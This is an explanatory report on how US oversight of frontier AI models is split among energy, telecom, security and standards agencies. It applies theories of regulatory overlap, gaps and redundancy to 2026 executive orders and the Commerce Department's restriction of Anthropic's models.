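# Interagency fragmentation and the oversight of frontier AI

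## What does it mean for AI oversight to be fragmented?

Interagency fragmentation occurs when more than one agency of the same government is involved in the same broad area of public need. Oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is fragmented in the United States, where energy regulators, telecom authorities, security services, standards bodies and several other offices each deal with part of it. Critics fear that a model could be dangerous without any of these agencies noticing the danger, assessing it or acting on it. The usual reply is that a large and complex subject needs more than one kind of expertise.

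In a hypothetical case, a company trains a new model in a large data centre. Its own tests show that the model can break into computer networks with little human help, and it plans to release the model in six weeks. Which official must the company tell? Who in government tests the model? Who decides whether the company may release it, and who can stop the release if the company will not wait?

In the United States, the closest thing to an answer is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order does not require the company to tell anyone, though the company may ask the government to look at the model through a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, determines whether the model's hacking ability passes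 a classified threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order does not answer the last two questions. It gives no official the power to hold back a release, and section 3 disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government acted by another route when the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp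 Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Commerce therefore acted on a warning that had gone to the Treasury. In July, Rasser writes, it was still unclear whether any third party had checked the finding before Commerce acted.

### Five functions of oversight

The four questions correspond to four jobs, and a fifth arises if the model is released and an intruder uses it to attack, say, a hospital. *Noticing* is learning that there may be a danger. *Evaluating* is finding out how serious it is. *Deciding* is judging whether the risk is acceptable and what should be done about it. *Enforcing* is making the company comply. *Responding to incidents* is limiting the damage after something goes wrong, for instance by getting software flaws patched before more attackers find them.

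*Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) divides government authority more finely, into nine functions that run from funding and research through standard setting and permitting to inspection and enforcement. Five are enough for frontier AI. Either division is useful because agencies that share a subject may each hold a different function, and an observer who looks only at the subject will call their authority overlapping when parts of it are distinct. Camacho and Glicksman also argue that an arrangement suited to one function can suit another badly. Several laboratories testing the same model might catch more problems than one would, but a company would find it much harder to deal with several offices that could each order a shutdown on different grounds.

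A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities before the developer makes it available. For example, testers might have the model try to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. The set of models that warrant this testing changes over time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts a model as "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day, so this year's frontier model may be ordinary next year. The label "covered frontier model" is narrower because its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

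Four kinds of agency could have some contact with the company in the example. Energy agencies may learn of the data centre early, because it needs a lot of electricity. Telecom authorities supervise the networks that people would use to reach the model and that an attack would travel over. Security services, meaning intelligence agencies and government cyber defence agencies such as the NSA or Britain's GCHQ, know how real attackers work and can judge what the model would add to their abilities. Science and standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop the measurements that sound tests depend on. The grouping is rough, since the Treasury and the export-control officials at Commerce were at the centre of events in June but fit none of the four.

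### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gap

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has needed exact words for crowded areas of government since 2010, when Congress told it to report every year on programmes with duplicative goals. Its standard definitions are in GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and congressional staff:

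- *Fragmentation* exists where several federal agencies, or several parts of one agency, deal with a single broad field of national need "and opportunities exist to improve service delivery".
- *Overlap* exists where several agencies or programmes have similar goals, pursue them through similar activities, or serve similar beneficiaries.
- *Duplication* exists where two or more agencies or programmes carry out the same activities, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries.

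If the NSA and a civilian laboratory both assess models for hacking ability, their work overlaps. It becomes duplication if they run the same tests on the same model for the same officials.

The last clause of GAO's first definition presupposes that the division could work better, which is awkward for anyone asking whether fragmentation does harm. Without that clause, the word describes only who is involved and doesn't imply failure. GAO's own practice is close to this. It cautions in the guide that its definitions indicate neither root causes nor good or bad outcomes, and in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) it accepts, as it did in 2015, that a complex or very large task may call for several agencies. The risks it associates there with badly managed fragmentation are poor information about whether programmes work, wasted money, barriers for users and fraud. The fear about frontier AI is instead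 that there will be a danger nobody handles.

GAO has no standard term for a gap in oversight, which here means a danger, or a step in handling it, that no agency has the duty, power and means to deal with. An agency with the power but no duty may never look for the danger, and one with the duty but no power can only warn about it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre illustrates a lack of means. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

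Oversight can have gaps even when many agencies share it. The survey for GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Oversight* (2014) found eight agencies with direct responsibility for product safety and at least twelve more in supporting roles. Agencies told GAO that this mix of expertise helped them address a wider range of hazards. For example, road-safety regulators cover a hand-held infant carrier when parents use it as a car seat, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers it the rest of the time. But for some recreational boating equipment, it was unclear whether the Commission or the Coast Guard had jurisdiction, and the two agencies seldom discussed it. On a GAO podcast about the study, Alicia Puente Cackley said some things could "fall between the cracks".

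The same check can be applied to frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 gives four agencies these roles in the five functions. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks.

| Function | Treasury | NSA | CISA | Commerce, through NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Helps design the voluntary framework | Helps design it | Helps design it | Gives advice |
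| Evaluating | Helps develop the cyber benchmark | Helps develop it; determines which models are "covered" | Helps develop it; advises on the label | Gives advice |
| Deciding on release | None | None | None | None |
| Enforcing against the developer | None | None | None | None |
| Responding to incidents | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Advises the clearinghouse | Advises it; issues directives to civilian agencies | None |

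All four agencies help evaluate models, but none has a say over their release. The order also gives the attorney general the task of prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that does not restrain developers. The noticing row is weaker than it looks because every entry depends on a company choosing to come forward. Another law may fill the two rows that the order leaves empty, so they do not prove a gap. In June, Commerce found a law that arguably did fill them. This gave it a claim to the power, but the order had not given it the duty to review models before release.

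### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements

Statutory authority is power that a law gives to an agency. A company cannot opt out of it, and it lasts until the legislature changes the law or a court narrows it. In June Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular activity needs an export licence, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains. A statute may still be a poor fit for what an agency uses it to regulate. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that remote use of a model on American servers counts as an export. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such remote access under export controls, because the controls had not traditionally applied to it.

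An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It can assign work and set deadlines, but agencies carry it out under existing law and with whatever money Congress has provided. The Treasury, for example, had made no specific budget request for its new clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A later president can also cancel an order. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. Some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's.

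A voluntary agreement depends on the company's consent. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that not every frontier developer signed one. The Service expects the 2026 voluntary framework to leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join. In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under another voluntary pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

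These distinctions can blur in practice. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only and amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI's statement confirms the request, but the think tank is inferring, reasonably, that the company complied for fear of Anthropic's fate. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the framework, because the administration finalised it in August and kept it from the public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

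### The claim to be tested

Divisions between a federation and its states, and between countries, are outside the question. An example of the federal-state division is the order Trump signed in December 2025, which was intended to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected the states to challenge any concrete step under it. Although GAO's guide and Camacho and Glicksman's framework can both be applied to relations between levels of government, the remedies differ. A legislature can move a duty from one of its agencies to another, but it may lack the constitutional power to take one from a state, and it cannot take one from a foreign government.

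Within a single government, the claim is that divided responsibility causes failures that would have been avoided if the same powers and money had been assigned differently. Keeping powers and money fixed makes the claim testable. Suppose the NSA knows what the model in the example can do and Commerce has the power to restrict it, but the knowledge does not reach Commerce in time. That failure supports the claim, because a single agency with both the knowledge and the power might have acted. If the company tells nobody because no law requires it to, the failure does not support the claim, because a single AI agency with the same powers would not know either. Likewise, moving CAISI to another department with the same $10 million would still leave it with an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

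Proposals for reform tend to change several things at once. Rasser wants a statutory review agency with new emergency powers and proper resources. If Congress created one and it worked, its success would not show whether the single agency, the powers or the money was responsible. Camacho and Glicksman argue that organisation matters, but they acknowledge that staff, resources and politics do too, and that useful evidence comparing structures is lacking.

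The boating equipment case comes closer to a clean test of whether divided oversight causes problems. In May 2015 the Coast Guard and the Consumer Product Safety Commission signed a policy document on reports of defects. The agency that receives a report now checks whether the item is within its jurisdiction and, if it may not be, contacts the other agency to decide which should act. The document created no new regulatory power, yet GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. Better coordination between the existing agencies was enough to satisfy the recommendation, which suggests that the division between them caused the problem. However, the original finding was only that hazards might go unregulated, which is weaker evidence than an accident would have been.

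## How does splitting responsibility create gaps?

The boating equipment that neither the Coast Guard nor the Consumer Product Safety Commission clearly covered is an example of what law professor Jacob Gersen calls *underlap*, where no agency has authority over a matter. In *Designing Agencies* (2011), Gersen explains that a legislature handing out authority chooses whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover a whole policy area or only part of it. He first set out the idea of underlap in a 2006 article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, and notes that scholars have paid it much less attention than duplication.

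### Hazards outside every mandate

Underlap can build up over decades. Legislators write each statute around the dangers they know about, such as tainted meat or failing banks, and their successors add new powers to the old ones. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, point out that the resulting system may be one nobody would vote for as a whole, even though majorities voted for every part. When a new hazard fits none of the statutes, each agency's lawyers correctly conclude that it is outside their own, and no agency deals with it.

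A field can have regulatory overlaps and gaps at the same time. Freeman and Rossi give the example of American finance, where five federal agencies each regulated part of the industry. Critics complained that several agencies could regulate the same institution while certain non-bank firms escaped regulation altogether. Adding a sixth agency with authority over banks would have left those firms unregulated.

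If no statute covers a hazard, merging two agencies won't help, because a merger adds no powers. A merger does settle the question when one of the agencies has the power but nobody is sure which. Authority over boating equipment seems to have been uncertain rather than missing, since the two agencies dealt with the problem by agreeing to consult each other.

Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary unclear on purpose, so that two agencies compete to build expertise and claim jurisdiction. This would work only if the agencies wanted jurisdiction, and he gives reasons to doubt that they always do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and lost the case in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate tobacco before it asserted the opposite. An agency may prefer to avoid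 a subject that would bring it controversy.

### Agencies that could act but do not

An agency with clear authority over a hazard may still leave it alone because another agency could deal with it. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), law professor William Buzbee explained this by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overuse a pasture that none of them owns. In his version, regulators share an opportunity to regulate and underuse it.

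Suppose three agencies each have partial authority over a problem. Whichever acts first pays for the research, fights the industry's lawyers and takes the blame if its rule fails. If the rule works, the other two share the benefit. If nobody acts and people get hurt, each agency can say that the other two could have acted. People who want something done also don't know which agency to press. Buzbee's examples, such as urban sprawl, often involve several levels of government, but agencies of a single government can face the same incentives. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives several agencies the same duty.

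The people who oversee agencies can also leave the monitoring to each other. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each make an effort to check on the same agency. Because the others benefit from whatever one overseer learns, each has a reason to let someone else do the work. For some levels of required effort, they monitor less than would serve their joint interests. This result is theoretical, and Freeman and Rossi mention that agencies sharing a field may report on each other, which could offset the problem by making oversight easier.

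Agencies also neglect duties that are secondary to their main mission, whether or not anyone else could take them on. Most agencies have several goals, and the people who fund and judge them can see some results more easily than others. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than it can measure the health of wildlife. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) examines how agencies cope with multiple goals. In a passage from the research quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), Biber argues that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings fewer rewards. Preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case of a hard-to-measure goal, because success produces no visible event.

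When a hazard is a secondary concern for every agency that shares responsibility for it, this neglect leaves a gap. Freeman and Rossi describe a milder version at the US border. Land agencies such as the Forest Service manage much of the border territory, but border patrol is secondary to their main job of balancing conservation with the use of natural resources.

Merging agencies would not necessarily cure neglect, because the merged agency would have more goals than either of its parts. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), performance suffers when staff are unsure which of an agency's roles has priority. An agency with a single mission might therefore do better, but in the same model, keeping competing missions together can still be better than separating them, because the underlying tasks may need coordination. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency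 Performance* similarly warns that separating missions inside one agency may end the conflict between them but cause coordination failures.

### Turf and withheld information

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency leaders often care less about gaining power than about autonomy, meaning the freedom to run their core tasks without rivals or interference. Leaders who want autonomy will fight any other agency that tries to take over a core task, turn down tasks that don't fit their agency's mission, and be wary of joint projects.

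Turf protection can therefore leave a hazard with too many agencies claiming it or with none. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a case with too many, in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission litigated in federal court over which had jurisdiction. A dispute like that wastes money, but it does not by itself leave a hazard unattended. That would happen if both agencies held back until the court ruled, or if the less capable agency won.

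Withheld information is more dangerous because the agency that could act may not know there is a problem. Officials may withhold information to protect a source, to control how others use it, or to remain the only people who understand the problem. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that Central Intelligence Agency officers learned in March 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda operative had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the Federal Bureau of Investigation at the time. He was later one of the hijackers. The commission also blamed confusion about the legal limits on sharing and about who was in charge of the case, so agencies protecting their own territory were at most part of the explanation.

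Putting a supervisor above the agencies does not remove their incentive to push a joint decision towards the outcome they prefer. Gersen describes research in which agency heads do this by giving a presidential supervisor biased information. The supervisor's coordinated policy could then be worse than the decisions the agencies would have made separately.

### Many offices that can delay

Some decisions require several agencies to agree, which Freeman and Rossi call a concurrence requirement. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from many regulators and land managers. Freeman and Rossi consider the collective action problems especially severe in such cases, since any one agency can block the whole project.

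Splitting responsibility can delay a restriction until it is too late, even if no office refuses to approve it. Suppose a company will release a dangerous model in six weeks, and four offices must approve any restriction on it. If the offices review the file one after another and each takes two weeks, the decision comes after eight weeks, when the model is already out. Reviewing the file at the same time would take only two weeks.

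Slow reviews leave the public exposed if the government needs all four offices to approve a restriction. If the company instead needed all four to approve the release, delays would keep the model off the market, harming the company and its customers. Complaints about red tape are usually about permission to do something, so they are weak evidence that divided authority leaves dangers unattended.

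### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He borrowed the argument from engineering, where a designer can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts by adding backups. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them fail shrinks very quickly as their number grows. Gersen gives the examples of jets with more than one engine and cars with both seat belts and airbags. Jonathan Bendor developed the theory for public administration in *Parallel Systems* (1985). Gersen cites him for the point that duplication reduces the chance of failure, particularly if the agencies' errors are uncorrelated.

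In an example from Freeman and Rossi, if the regulator responsible for offshore drilling failed to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of a rig might still reveal the problem. Overlap between agencies may also make it harder for companies to influence their regulator, since they would have to win over two agencies instead of one.

In banking, the danger came from too little overlap between regulators, according to Camacho and Glicksman (2019) in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*. Financial institutions could choose to be under the exclusive authority of the weakest regulator. Congress responded to the financial crisis with more coordination, but Camacho and Glicksman argue that more overlapping authority might have worked better, because institutions would have had less to gain from choosing their regulator. This case counts against a simple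 account in which dividing responsibility causes failure and merging agencies fixes it, because the problem was that each regulator had sole authority over some institutions.

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" because it lumps together quite different arrangements. They distinguish four:

- Several agencies have essentially the same function. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, for instance, though with different legal tools.
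- Each agency covers a different product or sector for the same purpose, as in food safety, where the Agriculture Department handles meat and poultry and the Food and Drug Administration handles most other food.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on certain tasks, as the land and law enforcement agencies do at the border.
- All the agencies must agree before something can happen.

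Each arrangement can fail in a different way. Agencies with the same function can back each other up, but each may also wait for the other to act. When agencies divide responsibility by product, they may miss a hazard that fits no product category. Cooperation between agencies with different missions can suffer from the neglect that Biber describes, and requiring unanimous agreement can cause delay. People often fail to settle whether overlap is good or bad because they have different arrangements in mind.

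A weakness in Landau's argument is that officials, unlike aircraft engines, may work less hard if they believe someone else is checking. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this using game theory. In the model, a political superior chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Redundancy can help the superior when the agencies' aims differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares her aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one.

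Gersen attributes the worse result to free-riding. An agency that cares about the outcome benefits from another agency's work, so it has a reason to do less itself. In AI oversight, agencies sincerely committed to safety could therefore be the ones that reduce their effort. Ting's model does not estimate how much real agencies do this, though, and the effect of splitting responsibility depends heavily on it.

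### A worked example

Suppose one agency is responsible for all hazards and misses 20% of them. If a second, equally good agency independently checks for the same hazards, it will miss 20% of those the first one missed, so only 4% of all hazards will get past both.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| One agency covers everything | 20% | 20% |
| Two independent agencies cover everything | 20% × 20% | 4% |
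| Two agencies, one of which slackens and misses 50% | 20% × 50% | 10% |
| Two agencies, both of which slacken and miss 50% | 50% × 50% | 25% |
| One agency, with 15% of hazards in nobody's remit | 15% + (20% × 85%) | 32% |
| Two independent agencies, with the same 15% in nobody's remit | 15% + (4% × 85%) | about 18% |

Duplication is fairly robust in this model, but it can backfire if both agencies rely on each other. If their individual miss rates rise to 50%, together they miss 25%, compared with 20% for a single agency. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 45%, whose square is 20%, so each agency's miss rate would have to more than double before the second agency did any harm. If only one of them slackens, the pair still does better than a single agency unless the slack one stops work entirely.

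Adding a second agency to the area already covered reduces the total share of hazards missed from 32% to about 18%. Adding more agencies there could never bring it below 15%, because they would still miss the hazards in nobody's remit. Extending the single agency's remit to all hazards would reduce the share missed to 20%, which is almost as low as with two agencies.

Unlike backups, handoffs make oversight less reliable. A warning that must pass through three handoffs, each succeeding 80% of the time, arrives 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If two agencies together catch 96% of hazards but send every warning along this chain, the official who can act would learn of only about 49% of hazards. A single agency that caught 80% and could act on its own findings would do much better, provided it did not lose warnings between its own departments.

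These figures assume that all hazards are equally serious, that false alarms have no downside, and that an agency that catches a hazard deals with it properly, except in the handoff example. They also assume that the second agency has its own budget. If the two agencies had to share one budget, each would probably miss more than 20%, but the split would still be worthwhile as long as each missed less than about 45%.

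The most important assumption is that the agencies' errors are independent. If *m* is each agency's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). With *m* at 20% and no correlation, this gives the 4% in the table. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives 12%, and with a perfect correlation it gives 20%, so the second agency adds nothing. Correlation also leaves less room for slackening, since a correlation of 0.5 lowers the break-even miss rate from about 45% to about 31%.

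Correlated errors are a concern for AI oversight. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA all help develop the same cyber benchmark. If they all rely on it, all three could miss a hacking skill that it does not test, and having several agencies involved would give false comfort. Correlation helps, however, when warnings pass through a chain of handoffs. If the same warnings tended to fail at every step, more warnings would get through overall, up to 80% in the extreme case.

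### How to recognise each mechanism

An investigator can look for different evidence of each mechanism that leaves a hazard unattended. The available cases are a biased sample, because inquiries usually follow disasters. When one agency misses a hazard and another catches it, there may be no inquiry, so the published record probably understates how often overlap works. Several mechanisms can also operate in one case, and evidence that fits one may have an innocent explanation.

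| Mechanism | Observable sign | What would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard outside every mandate | Lawyers at each agency concluded that they had no authority | An agency later acted under a statute it already had |
| Waiting for another agency | Several agencies knew of the hazard and had power over it, and each pointed to another | None of them knew about the hazard |
| Neglect of a secondary duty | An agency had the duty but gave it few staff and no performance target, while its main programmes did well | The agency asked for money for the duty and the legislature refused |
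| Turf or withheld information | One agency had the key facts in time and kept them from the agency that could act, or two agencies fought over who was in charge | A secrecy law barred sharing, or nobody saw that the facts mattered |
| Many offices able to delay | Officials had proposed a specific action, and the harm occurred while they waited for other offices to agree | A single office caused nearly all the delay |
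| Slackening by overlapping agencies | Each agency did fewer or shallower checks after the other began checking | Both agencies lost funding at the same time |
| Warning lost in handoffs | One office sent a warning, and the official with power to act received it late, in weakened form or not at all | The official received a clear warning in time and decided against acting |

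## What can each kind of US agency see and do about a frontier model?

Many US agencies have some contact with a company that trains a frontier model, but Congress created most of them to deal with electricity, telephone networks, foreign spies or trade. Energy regulators may hear about a data centre long before it opens without learning anything about the models that will run there. The agencies best able to judge a model usually see it only if the developer agrees. The Commerce Department's export-control office has real power over developers, but that power concerns access by foreigners.

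### Energy regulators

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale sales, while state utility commissions regulate sales to final customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) forecasts supply and demand and writes reliability standards, which utilities must follow once FERC approves them. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission network under a tariff, a set of prices and terms that it files with FERC.

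Demand forecasts already show these bodies how fast AI is growing. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) reports that PJM, a grid operator whose region spans 13 states, forecast a 32-gigawatt rise in peak demand between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts. A request for power shows where a site is, how much electricity it will draw and when, but not what a model trained there will be able to do.

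The main federal proceeding on these connections began on October 23, 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for "large loads", in this case electricity users above 20 megawatts. The law he used lets the secretary propose rules to FERC but leaves the decision to the commission. FERC then asked for comments on the questions listed in *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, such as whether data centres that agree to cut consumption at busy times should get faster reviews, and whether large users should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

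On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, instead of a national rule. Each order preliminarily found that the operator's tariff appeared unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for serving large loads, and gave the operator 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. FERC also raised the suggested threshold to 50 megawatts. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand, according to the lawyers Wilson and Li (2026) in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*.

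FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the separate orders were more legally durable than a single rule and better suited to regional differences, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Wilson and Li also think the orders are safer from challenges by the states, because the orders apply only to operators that FERC already regulates. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

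The operators could ask for up to 90 extra days, and the timing suggests that they used them. The initial 60 days plus the extension ended on Sunday, November 15, and major operators filed their proposals the next day (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review. By November 19, five operators had submitted plans (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The secretary's request has therefore produced a set of regional reforms that still need FERC's approval.

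The states keep a good deal of authority. FERC accepts that they will keep regulating where facilities go, which companies may sell electricity to large users, and the terms of those retail sales. The boundary between federal and state authority was at issue again in October, when FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to temporarily cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

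Curtailment is the closest thing energy regulators have to an off switch for a data centre, but its purpose is to keep the grid stable. In the June order, FERC describes itself as "a creature of statute" that can regulate only what Congress has assigned to it. It judges whether rates and terms are reasonable and free of undue discrimination. If it cut off a data centre because it feared the model inside, it would have trouble justifying that decision under its statute.

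### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department also runs national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Their work on AI models is separate from the large-load proceeding, though the same secretary oversees the laboratories and started the proceeding. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm or help with it. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyber attacks on the power grid. The department is also building places where developers can test new tools and hardware safely.

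These laboratories are well suited to testing models for nuclear risks because US law keeps most information about weapon design secret. A private company would struggle to write a realistic test or to recognise a dangerously accurate answer. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the Energy Department's laboratories need the developer's cooperation to test it, and a bad result does not give the department the power to stop a release. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, does not require the department to help design the cyber benchmark or the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. But National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days later, directs the energy secretary, the defence secretary, the intelligence director and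 the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing.

### The FCC and NTIA

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable. Its rules and the information it receives mostly concern carriers and other communications companies. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) includes proceedings on network disruptions, data breaches at carriers, submarine cable licences and the security of internet routing. Such rules could help the commission find out that an attack had knocked out a telephone network. Only one proceeding on the list mentions AI in its title, and it concerns unwanted robocalls and text messages.

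An executive order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025, might give the FCC a much larger role. It directs the chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. A demanding standard would give a federal agency a regular source of information that did not depend on developers' goodwill. A weak one could leave government as a whole with less information than before, because it would override state reporting rules.

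The FCC must act within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws, according to DWT. Commerce's deadline for the evaluation was March 11, 2026. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had not publicly released it and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had missed its deadline for a policy statement on AI. The FTC proposed its statement in July, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

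The FCC's proceeding appears not to have started by August. The agenda the commission released for publication that month has no entry for an AI reporting standard. This evidence is only suggestive, because the published list leaves out rules unlikely to have much effect on small businesses.

Commerce's delay in finishing its evaluation also held up a second agency, the Justice Department. The department's task force for challenging state AI laws had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) appeared, partly because the task force was waiting for Commerce to refer laws to it. Splitting the work among agencies made this possible, but a single agency that had to finish the same evaluation before acting could have been just as late.

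Even if the proceeding begins, the FCC may lack the authority to finish it. The dispute started before Trump's order, in September 2025, when the commission opened an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks and asked about state and local laws that govern or limit uses of AI. Industry groups urged it to rely on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. PYMNTS reports that a group of states told the commission to drop the idea.

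In a filing that the California Attorney General published, state attorneys general contend that section 253 does not cover AI because AI is a kind of software and an information service. They add that the FCC has never tried to regulate software. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two other organisations also objected that Congress never gave the FCC jurisdiction to override state AI rules.

The industry's reading is most plausible for a state law that stops a carrier from using AI to run its network. It is much harder to apply to a law about a developer's safety tests, since the tests don't affect whether anyone can provide telephone or internet service. A more important limit for oversight is that Section 253 only empowers the FCC to remove state barriers. Even on a generous reading, it would not obviously let the FCC demand reports from AI developers, and an executive order cannot give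 the agency that power.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr told lawmakers that the commission would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. He may face more questions in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and lawmakers have raised FCC oversight, among other topics, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

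The other federal telecom authority is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that distributes money for broadband. The December order uses that money to pressure states with AI laws the administration dislikes. About $21 billion in broadband funds remained unspent, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). Withholding the money might persuade a state to drop a law, but it would not give NTIA any information about a frontier model or any control over its developer.

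### Security services

By monitoring foreign communications, the NSA might learn that a foreign government had stolen an American model or was using one to attack hospitals. The agency has much less freedom to watch an American developer, because US law restricts its domestic surveillance. For information about a new American model, it mostly depends on the voluntary framework.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads work on the classified cyber benchmark, with help from the Defense Department, CISA and two White House officials. A finding that a model is "covered" gives the NSA no power over the developer.

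CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, for example to patch a flaw by a certain date. It can also offer tools and advice to states, hospitals and power companies. It could make the Labor Department protect itself against a new hacking model, but it could only urge a private hospital to do so, and it has no authority over the model itself.

Once the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suspects a crime, it can seek a search warrant, seize equipment and arrest people. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 gives priority to AI-related cases under three criminal statutes, which cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These statutes would apply to someone who stole a model or used one to break into a bank, but training a model that is able to break into banks is not by itself an offence under them. The FBI's powers are therefore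 most useful after an attack has begun.

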